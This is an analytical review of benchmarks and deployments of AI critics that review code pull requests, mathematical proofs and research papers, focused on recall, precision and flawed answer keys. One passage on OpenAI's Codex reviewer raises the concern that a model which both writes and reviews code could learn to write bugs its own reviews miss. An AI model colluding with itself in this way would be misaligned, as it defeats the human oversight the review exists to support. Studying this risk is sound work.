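CriticGPT commented on short, self-contained programs, but a reviewer in a working project judges pull requests, which are proposed changes to a team's shared code. Early tools gave the model only the diff, the list of added and removed lines. Reviewing only the diff is fast, but a change can look correct and still break code in a file that the diff does not show.

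*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's Codex reviewer, which can search all of a project's files and run code to test a suspicion before reporting it. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than it did with the diff alone. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

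Anthropic's Code Review, released in March 2026, uses several agents, each a copy of a model working on its own part of the task. The agents search for bugs in parallel, check what they find to filter out false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The developer gets one summary comment and a note at each affected line. Large changes get more agents and a more thorough review. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

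Both companies try to limit the number of comments that waste an engineer's time. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall, because developers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong. They want a reviewer to post the comments with the highest value of

p·S − V − (1 − p)·F,

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost it saves if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the extra harm done by a false alarm.

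Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a real bug would take an hour to deal with later, the comment is worth posting when the probability that it is correct, p, is above about 21%. If the bug would take only 10 minutes, p has to be above 75%. A reviewer that follows this rule reports a possible serious bug even when it is unsure, but mentions a small one only when it is fairly sure. Some correct comments are not worth posting, such as a note about a typo in someone's private research notebook.

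A critic that helps to train a code-writing model can raise many false alarms without wasting anybody's time, so OpenAI puts more weight on catching every possible mistake than it does for a critic that reviews code for users. It therefore treats the two as separate training tasks. Users of the Codex reviewer can also use written instructions to set how much it reports, from only the most certain and critical bugs to everything it finds.

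### What engineers do with the comments

OpenAI and Anthropic judge their AI code reviewers partly by how engineers respond. At OpenAI, where the Codex reviewer checks every pull request, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Outside the company, more than 80% of the reactions users leave on its comments are positive. In October 2025, the tool was reviewing over 100,000 external pull requests a day.

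A code change is reasonable evidence that a comment was useful, but the share of comments that lead to changes isn't the same as precision. An author may agree with a comment but decide the bug isn't worth fixing, or may accept a needless change because it is quicker than arguing. Needless changes are easy to accept when Codex also writes the fix, as it often does. The 80% figure is weaker evidence because it covers only users who chose to react.

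The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests by people. OpenAI watches this gap because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and might learn to write bugs that its own reviews miss. Trębacz and colleagues consider the two rates similar enough to suggest that this has not happened, but they acknowledge that the two groups of pull requests differ in other ways.

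Anthropic's figure of under 1% depends on what engineers do when they disagree with a finding. Suppose the tool reports 1,000 findings and engineers mark 8 as incorrect. If they gave a verdict on every finding, the error rate is 0.8%. If they gave a verdict on only 40 and ignored the rest, it could be 20%. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of findings that received a verdict, so engineers may rarely object because few findings are wrong or because they skip comments they find unhelpful.

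The company also reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%. That count presumably includes the tool's own comments, so the increase mainly shows that the tool comments often. The tool reported findings on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each, and on 31% of changes of fewer than 50 lines. One of the small changes it flagged was a single line that would have stopped users from logging in to a live service. The engineer fixed it and said they would not have noticed the problem alone.

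Data from public projects are less favourable. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) cites an earlier large analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents. Chowdhury and Ferdous's own study used pull requests written by coding agents. The abstract refers to 19,450 pull requests, but the data description shows that this is the number of review comments, which came from 3,177 pull requests. They analysed the 3,109 pull requests left after excluding bots that automate workflows and do not review code.

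Project members merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only bots had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. This gap does not show that the bots reviewed badly, because people may not have commented on pull requests they had no interest in merging, and a reviewer that finds a fatal bug should make merging less likely.

Chowdhury and Ferdous also looked at the 98 bot-reviewed pull requests that developers closed without merging. In 60% of them, fewer than a third of the comments contained anything the researchers counted as useful. They searched for keywords about problems such as crashes, security holes and poor performance, then checked the matching comments by hand, so a useful comment with none of the keywords counted as noise. The most frequent bot, on 36 of the 98, was GitHub's security scanner. It and several of the other bots were conventional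 scanning programs rather than language models, so the result is a poor guide to language-model critics.

### Tests with known flaws

Independent researchers have built several tests from the histories of public projects. The researchers know of at least some flaws in each pull request, so these tests can measure recall, which user reactions cannot.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for a substantive change in half of them. For the rest, reviewers had requested no such change, and the researchers found no later fix that would suggest a missed bug. A model extracted the requested changes from the discussions, and two people checked each pull request.

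Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a tool called PR-Review, had the best F1 score in the paper's main comparison, 19.38%, with 16.7% precision and 23.2% recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. Outside that comparison, GPT-5 with the same tool reached 20.85%, and merging five reviews by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its score to 23.84%.

Merging reviews helped because each one found different problems. Five runs of one model had only 27 of the requested changes in common. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten reviews of each pull request and combined them into one, its recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%, while its precision stayed at about 17%. The researchers told the model to discard weak points as it combined the reviews, because simply pooling them would normally lower precision.

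*CR-Bench* uses bugs that human reviewers missed. Pereira and colleagues started from bug reports in public Python projects and traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it. They used a model to judge which bugs a careful reviewer could have caught and kept only those, which left 174 in the verified set. GPT-5.2, reading the diff once, found 27% of the bugs, and 3.56% of its comments pointed to one. A second agent, which reread its own review to look for missed bugs, found 33%, and 5.1% of its comments pointed to one.

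A later version of the test, *CR-Bench-v2*, covers eight agents and one commercial product, Gemini Code Assist. The best agents again found about a third of the bugs, and Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. With the extra rereading step, the two strongest models found nearly half of the high-severity bugs and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

The two versions have opposite results on whether rereading adds noise. Rereading lowered the share of GPT-5.2's comments that a model judge considered useful from 84% to 66% in the first version, but raised it from 82% to 90% in the second, which used the same judge.

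*SWE-PRBench* uses human reviewers' comments on 350 merged pull requests as its reference list of issues, and tests eight models on 100 of those pull requests. Given the diff and a short summary, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues that people had raised. (The abstract gives the lower limit as 15%, but the lowest figure in the results is 21%.) Averaged over three set-ups, 19% to 42% of the models' comments reported hallucinated flaws.

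In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reference list of code issues more complete. They began with 391 issues from human reviews of 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. Eighty software engineers then checked 2,145 comments by six language models and added 1,114 valid issues from them. Nearly three-quarters of the issues on the final list were therefore missing from the original human reviews.

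On this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 42.9% recall and 8.7% precision when given only the code changes and their description. When it ran inside Claude Code, an agent program that can search the repository, it made far fewer comments, and its recall fell to 10.1% while its precision rose to 39.9%.

| Test and reviewer | Where the known flaws came from | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human reviewers' requests | 23% | 17% |
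| Pereira and colleagues, GPT-5.2, single reading | Bugs found after merging | 27% | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 without tools | Human reviews and checked model comments | 47% | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | Human reviews and checked model comments | 10% | 40% |

The tests do not clearly confirm OpenAI's finding that access to the whole project helps. In *SWE-PRBench*, all eight models scored lower when the prompt included surrounding code as well as the diff, even though the added code made the prompt at most a quarter longer. In Zeng and colleagues' study, an agent that could explore the repository also did worse than PR-Review. GPT-5.2, running inside Claude Code, found only 3% of the issues on Zhang and colleagues' list.

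One possible explanation is that OpenAI trained its reviewer to use the repository, while these tests gave general models either extra text or a set of tools and a prompt. The models in *SWE-PRBench* and the agents in both versions of *CR-Bench* could not look anything up or run code. Those results are therefore weak evidence about reviewers that can, apart from Gemini Code Assist, whose inner workings Google does not disclose.

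The models tested are also out of date. In the Django study by Shen and colleagues, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 rejected just over half of the wrong changes. This suggests that recall has improved, although rejecting a bad change for any reason is easier than naming a particular bug in it.

### Why precision ranges from 4% to over 99%

Each pull request in *CR-Bench* has one known bug, and a comment counts towards precision only if it identifies that bug, so the other comments are not necessarily wrong. The GPT-5.2 agent found 47 of the 174 bugs and made about 1,320 comments, or between seven and eight per pull request, which gives a precision of 3.56%. If it had found all 174 bugs with the same number of comments, its precision would still have been only 13%.

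A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated 83.6% of the same comments useful, because it also credited valid remarks about other matters. The true precision, counting every real flaw, is probably between the two figures, since the lower one counts real bugs other than the known ones as errors and the higher one includes nitpicks. *CR-Bench-v2* no longer reports precision, only the share of known bugs found and the share of comments judged useful.

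Model judgments of whether a review comment is useful are very unreliable. Three judge models scored the same set of GPT-5.2's comments under three sets of instructions, and the share rated useful ranged from 15% to 99%. The lowest figure came from instructions the researchers had meant to be lenient. The share of known bugs that the comments were judged to have found varied much less, from 22% to 31%, because it is easier to decide whether a comment describes a specific bug than whether it is worth reading.

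People also disagree about how to classify review comments. Three experienced developers labeled 60 comments as identifying the known bug, making another valid suggestion, or being noise. Any two developers gave the same label 48% to 75% of the time, depending on the pair.

Tests based on human reviews have a similar problem with comments that match nothing on the reference list. For example, Anthropic's reviewer found a bug in TrueNAS storage software that kept wiping a store of encryption keys. The bug predated the pull request and was in code next to the lines the request changed. A human reviewer would have little reason to look there, so a test that used the human review as its answer key would count this finding as a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues added 1,114 issues, which shows how often this can happen. *SWE-PRBench* partly avoids the problem by sorting unmatched comments into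 plausible and fabricated ones.

But the longer list is also biased. Zhang and colleagues extended it using comments from six models, including all five that they tested. The list omits any flaw that none of the six models noticed and no human reviewer raised, so the tested models' recall on the complete set of flaws is probably lower than measured.

The share of sound pull requests in a benchmark also affects measured precision. Zeng and colleagues count every comment on their 500 sound pull requests as a false alarm. Their breakdown for Gemini 2.5 Pro implies a precision of about 33% on the pull requests that needed changes, compared with 17% overall. Neither *CR-Bench* nor *SWE-PRBench* includes a group of sound pull requests, so their results do not show how often a reviewer would flag problems in good code.

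Some of the 500 may contain bugs, because a bug that nobody has noticed yet would leave no trace in the history. But when the researchers examined 100 of the false alarms about how the code behaved, most did look like mistakes by the model. In 48, the model had ignored surrounding code that made the change safe. In one of these, it warned that a line would fail if a variable had the wrong type, although the same pull request guaranteed the right type. Another 16 were too vague to act on, such as advice to verify some new logic without naming anything wrong with it.

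A model's measured recall depends on who chose the flaws it is tested on. In the set by Zeng and colleagues, only about a third of the requested changes affect what the program does. The rest concern matters such as code organisation, where one reviewer may request a change that another would not. GPT-5 found 36% of all the requested changes but 65% of those that affect behaviour. The second figure is more useful to a team that mainly wants to catch bugs.

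OpenAI's own measurements of recall have a similar limit. Trębacz and colleagues tested how many known issues the reviewer found when it had less computation to think with. It still found a large share of them with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But the known issues were ones that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, so the test left out bugs that the earlier model had missed, which are probably harder to find. As the computation shrank, the reviewer's recall fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

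### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers often add a "Fixes:" tag to a bug fix, naming the earlier patch that caused the bug, so the kernel has an unusually good record of its bugs. Google's Sashiko, announced in March 2026, automatically reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list. Roman Gushchin, the developer who announced it, tested it on 1,000 recent bugs whose fixes had these tags. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, according to LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system*.

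This is well above the recall in *CR-Bench*, which also used bugs that human reviewers had missed. Gushchin did not filter out bugs that would be hard to spot in review, so his set was not easier in that respect. Sashiko used a newer model than the *CR-Bench* agents, and it reviews each patch in several stages with detailed kernel-specific instructions. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these differences affected recall.

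Human reviewers missed every bug in the test of Sashiko because Gushchin chose bugs that had already got past human review. Their score of zero therefore doesn't support the suggestion in Sashiko's documentation that the tool is in some sense already better than people. A fair comparison would also include the bugs that reviewers caught before the patches joined the kernel, some of which Sashiko might have missed.

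A test on known bugs also does not measure false alarms. From a limited number of manual checks, Sashiko's developers roughly estimate the rate of false reports as "well within 20% range", and they describe most of these reports as a grey area rather than clear errors. The tool's output also changes from run to run, so it may miss a bug on one run and find it on the next.

Developers disagree about how serious a problem false reports are. Commenting on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, pbonzini (2026, *Everyone insane or what?*) wrote that most developers he had talked to found the rate of false reports acceptable. The AI reviewer Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his sets of patches, including some small bugs. He compared its false alarms to the questions human maintainers ask. Even so, he thought patch authors should read the reports before submitting their work,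 and that maintainers should not yet have to read them.

Another developer, pm215, rejected the comparison because answering a human reviewer's mistaken question teaches the reviewer about the code, while time spent explaining an error to a tool is a "pure loss". He cited the makers of Coverity, an older program that scans code for bugs, who considered a false-alarm rate above 30% clearly bad and aimed for less than 20%. They also found that users may give up on a tool if its first few reports are wrong, and then ignore the real bugs it finds later. Sashiko's estimated rate would meet the target of less than 20%, if the estimate is accurate. pbonzini replied that some mistaken reports are still useful because they show where the code needs an explanatory comment.

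Besides wasting time, false alarms could lead developers to add bugs. In the discussion with Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, another reader, iabervon, pointed out that a developer might believe a convincing but wrong report and "fix" correct code. If this happened often enough, a reviewer that caught half of all bugs could still make the code worse. Paf thought the concern overblown. In his experience, Sashiko was rarely wrong when it stated firmly that something was a bug, and it phrased its weaker comments as doubts. Neither had data on how many bugs developers had added this way, but the CTRL experiments in the previous section measured a similar effect, in which a model following a critic's advice broke some programs that already worked.

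### Security flaws and working exploits

Some security findings can be settled without an engineer's opinion. If a reviewer claims that an attacker could take over a server, someone can write an exploit (a program that carries out the attack) and run it on a test machine. If it works, the flaw is real. Such tests are particularly useful to projects that receive many false security reports.

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Within days, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK. Those attacks are stronger evidence that the flaws were dangerous than approval from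 any number of engineers would be.

However, precision and recall cannot be calculated for the PHP case without knowing how many other flaws the models reported, how many of those turned out to be false, and what the models missed. A failed exploit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a real flaw may need a more skilful attack. The method works only for flaws with an effect that somebody can trigger, so it cannot confirm that a program does the wrong thing when nobody has written down what it should do.

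### Relying on a clean review

A missed bug does more harm if engineers assume the code is sound because the AI reviewer found no bugs. Trębacz and colleagues call such over-reliance a serious risk. They report that merged changes at OpenAI now need bug fixes less often, which suggests that the reviewer helps on balance, but they do not say how much less often or rule out other causes. Neither they nor Anthropic report how often engineers read code less carefully after an AI review finds no bugs. To measure the effect directly, researchers could take bugs that an AI reviewer missed and compare how many of them engineers catch with and without seeing its review.

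At these recall rates, a clean review should change an engineer's mind only a little. Suppose one pull request in ten contains a serious bug, and a reviewer finds a third of these bugs and raises no false alarms. Among 1,000 pull requests, 100 have a serious bug and the reviewer flags 33 of them. Of the 967 that get a clean review, 67 still have a serious bug, so a clean review lowers the chance of one only from 10% to about 7%. With Sashiko's recall of 53%, it would fall to about 5%.

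An engineer who used to catch half of the 100 bugs would therefore miss 67 instead of 50 after starting to skip changes that the first reviewer marked clean. If the engineer kept reading every change as carefully as before, and was as likely to catch the bugs the reviewer missed as any others, only about 33 would remain.

Anthropic's reviewer leaves the decision to approve pull requests to a person. *CR-Bench-v2* likewise recommends using review agents to assist people, not to decide alone what gets merged. In its tests, the judges rated an average of 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, but the tool missed more than nine in ten of the known bugs. A team that read those comments would probably think well of the tool and could not tell from them how much it had missed.

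## How well do critics find errors in reasoning and proofs?

Critics usually have to judge a proof from its text alone, whereas they can often run the code they review. Kong and colleagues tested critics on model-written proofs they had collected. GPT-5.5, one of the best, rejected 73% of the flawed proofs but gave the right reasons for only 55%. It also rejected about one in five sound proofs.

### Three tasks of rising difficulty

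The easiest task for a critic is to say whether an answer is wrong. It is harder to find the first wrong step, and harder still to explain the error correctly. Take this attempt to solve √(2x + 3) = x:

1. Squaring both sides gives 2x + 3 = x².
2. Rearranging gives x² − 2x − 3 = 0.
3. Factoring gives (x − 3)(x + 1) = 0.
4. The solutions are therefore x = 3 and x = −1.

The answer is wrong because x = −1 makes the left side of the original equation 1 and the right side −1. Squaring can introduce false solutions, and step 4 accepts both candidates without checking them. A critic that objects to the factoring in step 3 gives the right verdict but the wrong location. Another critic might say that step 4 is wrong because x = 3 does not satisfy the equation. Its verdict and location are both right, but an author who relied on its explanation would delete the true solution and keep the false one.

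In long proofs, models often make small mistakes before the error that invalidates the argument, so the experts in Kong and colleagues' study read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first mistake.

### Finding the first wrong step

In 2023, Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that language models were poor at locating mistakes in a chain of reasoning, but could often correct the answer when told where the mistake was. This suggested that finding errors was the main difficulty. ProcessBench, a test released in December 2024, made finding the first error a standard task. The critic reads a step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem and either names the first wrong step or says there is none.

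Most ProcessBench problems have a single final answer, and fairly weak models wrote the solutions. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, built a harder test from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which call for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. They marked 42% of the steps as wrong, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

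The researchers scored 29 critics with a balanced measure,

2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of sound items that the critic passes and b is the share of flawed items that it handles correctly. In the location task, handling a flawed solution correctly means naming the exact step where it first goes wrong. A critic that passes everything scores zero. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Critic | Is each step right? | Is the whole solution right? | Which step is the first wrong one? |
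|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

All five critics did much worse at locating the first error than at judging the whole solution. Good results on the older test, ProcessBench, also carried over poorly to the newer one. Llama 3.3 70B had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to score individual steps fell from 78.3, among the best ProcessBench results, to 37.3 on the newer test.

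Weak critics failed mainly by calling almost every step correct. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. The critic, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, marked the step correct without mentioning the gap. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases but dealt with only one, and the same critic marked that correct too.

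Asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first "wrong" as the error's location raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker critics did worse this way. Longer reasoning also raised gpt-oss-120B's step-by-step score, from 61.5 at its lowest effort setting to 74.6 at its highest. The newest of these critics date from 2025, so current models would probably score higher.

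### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The test by Kong and colleagues covers newer models and more advanced material, from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Unlike *Hard2Verify*, it also checks explanations.

| Critic | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
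| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% |

The critics that caught the most flaws also raised the most false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.8 rejected a flawed proof, its reasons matched the experts' about 92% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5.

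Which of the two is more useful depends on how many proofs are flawed. If one proof in ten were flawed, about 28% of the proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected would be flawed, compared with 54% of those that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected. Among the proofs they passed, 3.6% would be flawed with GPT-5.5 and 6.7% with Opus. A mathematician with little time to check false alarms might prefer Opus, while someone about to build on the result might prefer GPT-5.5.

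These error rates come from deliberately difficult cases. Kong and colleagues had an open model judge each candidate proof several times, and removed the proofs that were easy to judge. Critics would probably do better on a random sample of model-written proofs.

In one analysis, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs, but it rarely invented a flaw. In 94 of the cases it was too strict, treating steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out, or harmless choices of notation, as serious errors.

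It also passed 112 flawed proofs. About two-thirds of these contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps or circular arguments, and another 22% were incomplete or cited earlier steps incorrectly. Kong and colleagues conclude that critics struggle when finding an error requires looking at the whole argument. But they do not report how common each kind of error was among all the flawed proofs. If two-thirds of all the flawed proofs had reasoning errors, a critic that missed errors at random would show the same pattern.

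Training on expert judgements helped a much smaller model, the open 35-billion-parameter Intern-S2-Preview, reject flawed proofs. On 94 proofs held out of training, it at first rejected 52% of the flawed ones and 24% of the sound ones. Rewarding it for correct verdicts raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected to 67%, and rewarding it for correct reasons as well raised that share to 72%. With either reward, it also rejected more of the sound proofs, about 34%.

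The team then added harder examples and about 1,200 sound proofs made by repairing flawed ones. With these, the model rejected 77% of the flawed proofs and 19% of the sound ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 80% of the flawed proofs and 37% of the sound ones. The difference in false alarms between the two models is large, although the sample of 94 is small.

### Is finding a flaw easier than solving the problem?

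The case for using weaker critics to check stronger models rests on the idea that finding a mistake is easier than avoiding one. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) report figures that support this idea. They propose comparing models on problems that are too hard for people to write an answer key for. An answer counts as correct unless a critic can point to a specific error that others can check, such as a counterexample to one step.

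Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier for language models than avoiding them. They had eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, write 352 mathematics questions, answer one another's questions and criticise the answers. In a follow-up analysis, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged both the answers and the critiques. Depending on the model, it rated 16% to 99% of the answers as correct and agreed with 88% to 96% of the critiques. GPT-3.5 had the lowest score for answers, yet GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of its critiques.

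The judge is itself a language model, so if it misses the same subtle errors as the critics, it will agree with them and both will be wrong.

The published scores also point to a more basic problem. Besides the agreement rate, the paper gives an F1 score for each model's critiques. F1 gives no credit for agreement on whichever verdict counts as negative. If a is the agreement rate and all the agreement is on the positive verdict, then

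F1 = 2a / (1 + a).

For GPT-3.5, a is 0.953, so this formula gives 0.976, the published score. The formula also matches the published scores of the other seven models to within 0.002. Nearly all the agreement was therefore on a single verdict. A program that always returned that verdict would have agreed with the judge about as often, so figures like these cannot show that GPT-3.5 can tell a sound answer from a flawed one.

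In the main experiment, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided whether a critique was valid when model judges were not unanimous. Replacing their decisions with those of a single model, even GPT-3.5, hardly changed the ranking of the eight models. But these judges were given a specific alleged error and the arguments for and against it, which is an easier task than searching a whole solution for an error.

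Marro and colleagues also looked for pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question that contradicted each other. At least one answer in each such pair must be wrong, so the critics must have missed an error. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14% to 19% in pairs with an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% in pairs from the four strongest models. This sets only a lower limit on missed errors, because two strong models can make the same mistake and agree.

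Pandit and colleagues compared checking with solving by having three models grade their own solutions. On most problems, each model judged more of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a critic that approves every step is right about exactly the steps that are correct, and so scores the same at checking as at solving. To score higher at checking, a critic needs to catch only a few errors without raising many false alarms.

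Kong and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they required critics to give the right reasons. Eleven models, counting GPT-5.5's two effort settings separately, tried to prove 31 doctoral-level results and judged 91 proofs of the same results. The weakest prover, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 6% of its attempts but correctly rejected 32% of the flawed proofs. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 62% and 64%. A weak model can therefore catch some flawed proofs of results it could not prove itself, though it misses most of them.

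Models that were better at proving also tended to be better at rejecting flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between proving ability and the balanced score, which also counts false alarms, was only 0.21. GPT-5.5 was the best prover but rejected nearly half of the sound proofs in this group.

### Errors in research papers

A research paper is harder to check than an exam solution because it is longer, may rely on results in other papers, and leaves out steps that specialists take for granted. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test made up of 83 papers with 91 errors. The papers' own authors had acknowledged each error, and each had led to a correction or retraction. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports matched a known error. With four attempts at each paper, it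 found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs at least once, but none of the duplicated figures.

Later results on the mathematical errors are much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tests critics on the 29 faulty equations and proofs in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading, and Google's tool, built on the same model, found 89.7%. The tool divides each paper into sections and gives the harder ones more computation. Separate agents then check each section with access to the whole paper, and a final agent merges their reports and searches the web to catch invented references. For one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim about linear maps in its single reading, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

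Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with o3's 21.1%, which exaggerates the progress. The o3 score also covers the duplicated figures and other errors unrelated to proofs, and it was graded more strictly. The researchers also don't report how many nonexistent errors the tool flagged in these papers.

Three other tests used inserted errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker for published AI papers on 90 inserted mistakes and had people review its reports on unaltered papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers with 357 inserted errors, ranging from subtle to blatant. It measured both missed errors and false reports.

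| Test | Errors | Recall of the best system | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 natural | 21% | 94% of reports matched no known error |
| *To Err Is Human* | 90 inserted | 60% | People rejected 17% of reports |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 natural | 90% | No figure |
| Litvak | 100 inserted | 71% | No figure |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 inserted | 71% | 3% of reports on unaltered papers |
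| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 inserted | 81% | 13% of reports on unaltered papers |

Detection rates varied widely between models. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the inserted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Two small open models built for reviewing papers found less than 3%.

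Tools helped when they supplied information the model lacked. Skepthical, a reviewer built by Zubeldia and colleagues, has to retrieve and read the cited papers. It found 47% of the astrophysics errors that misrepresented a cited paper, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have retrieved the papers too, but never did. On the machine-learning papers, Skepthical had no such advantage, perhaps because the models already knew that literature well.

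Litvak's best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake.

### How many of the reports are real?

Estimates of precision on research papers vary even more than in code review, partly for the same reason. Son and colleagues count every report that matches none of the known errors as false, arguing that real errors outside the list were highly unlikely in their case studies. *To Err Is Human* casts some doubt on that assumption for other fields. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of its checker's 316 reports on 60 published AI papers, or more than four real mistakes per paper. They considered only 86 of those mistakes substantive, so only about 27% of all the reports were useful to a reader who wants to know whether a paper's conclusions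 hold.

Weaker critics report errors in nearly everything they review. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three open models by asking them whether published articles from eight journals contained clear errors. Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in almost all of the articles, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in over 90% of those from six of the journals, so a "yes" from these models gives almost no information about an article. In an informal check, some of the alleged errors were wrong, some were trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and some were plausible.

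The low rates of false reports in the newest test should be treated with some caution. Skepthical raised 106 complaints about the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the checkers judged only 2.8% of them clearly false. But a language model first picked out the clear complaints and dropped the tentative ones, and ambiguous cases did not count as false. Other models then judged many of the complaints, while Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical ones. The only human check covered one paper and concerned the detection of inserted errors, not false reports.

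Even by this lenient standard, the checkers judged 30% of the leading systems' complaints about mathematics false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. A critic can therefore have a low overall rate of false complaints and still be wrong about most of the mathematical errors it reports.

Authors' opinions of Google's tool were similarly mixed. Google offered an earlier version to authors before the submission deadlines of STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, and ICML, a machine-learning conference. More than 90% of survey respondents found it mostly or very helpful, and 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said it had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. However, only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Authors know their papers well enough to dismiss a false complaint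 quickly, which an outside reader may be unable to do.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores depend on knowing which answers are right, and the people who write tests of advanced problems often make mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check six well-known sets of physics problems, including CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges. The physicists reviewed 56 of the CritPt challenges and found faults in 21. They repaired 19 and dropped two.

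One CritPt challenge is to find the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins, but it doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. A critic that checked solutions against the official answer could therefore reject a valid solution that used the other convention.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% under CritPt's official scoring and 87.5% on the 54 challenges that the experts kept. Repairs to the questions explain little of this increase, because the model already scored 83% on the original wording of all 56 challenges when the researchers graded its answers against the experts' solutions. The official solutions are not public, so the experts could not compare them with their own. A single expert reviewed each challenge and could use AI tools, so the experts' solutions may also contain mistakes.

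For four of the other sets, reviewers examined 250 answers by GPT-5.6 Sol that the official grading had rejected. In 143 cases the question or the official answer was faulty, and in 95 the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer, for example because it was written in an equivalent form. Only 12 were real mistakes by the model. If critics were tested against the original grading, one that rightly accepted the other 238 answers would appear to have missed 238 errors. Because Ansari and colleagues examined only rejected answers in these four sets, they could not find wrong answers that the graders had accepted. When two reviewers classified the same case, they chose different labels 29% of the time.

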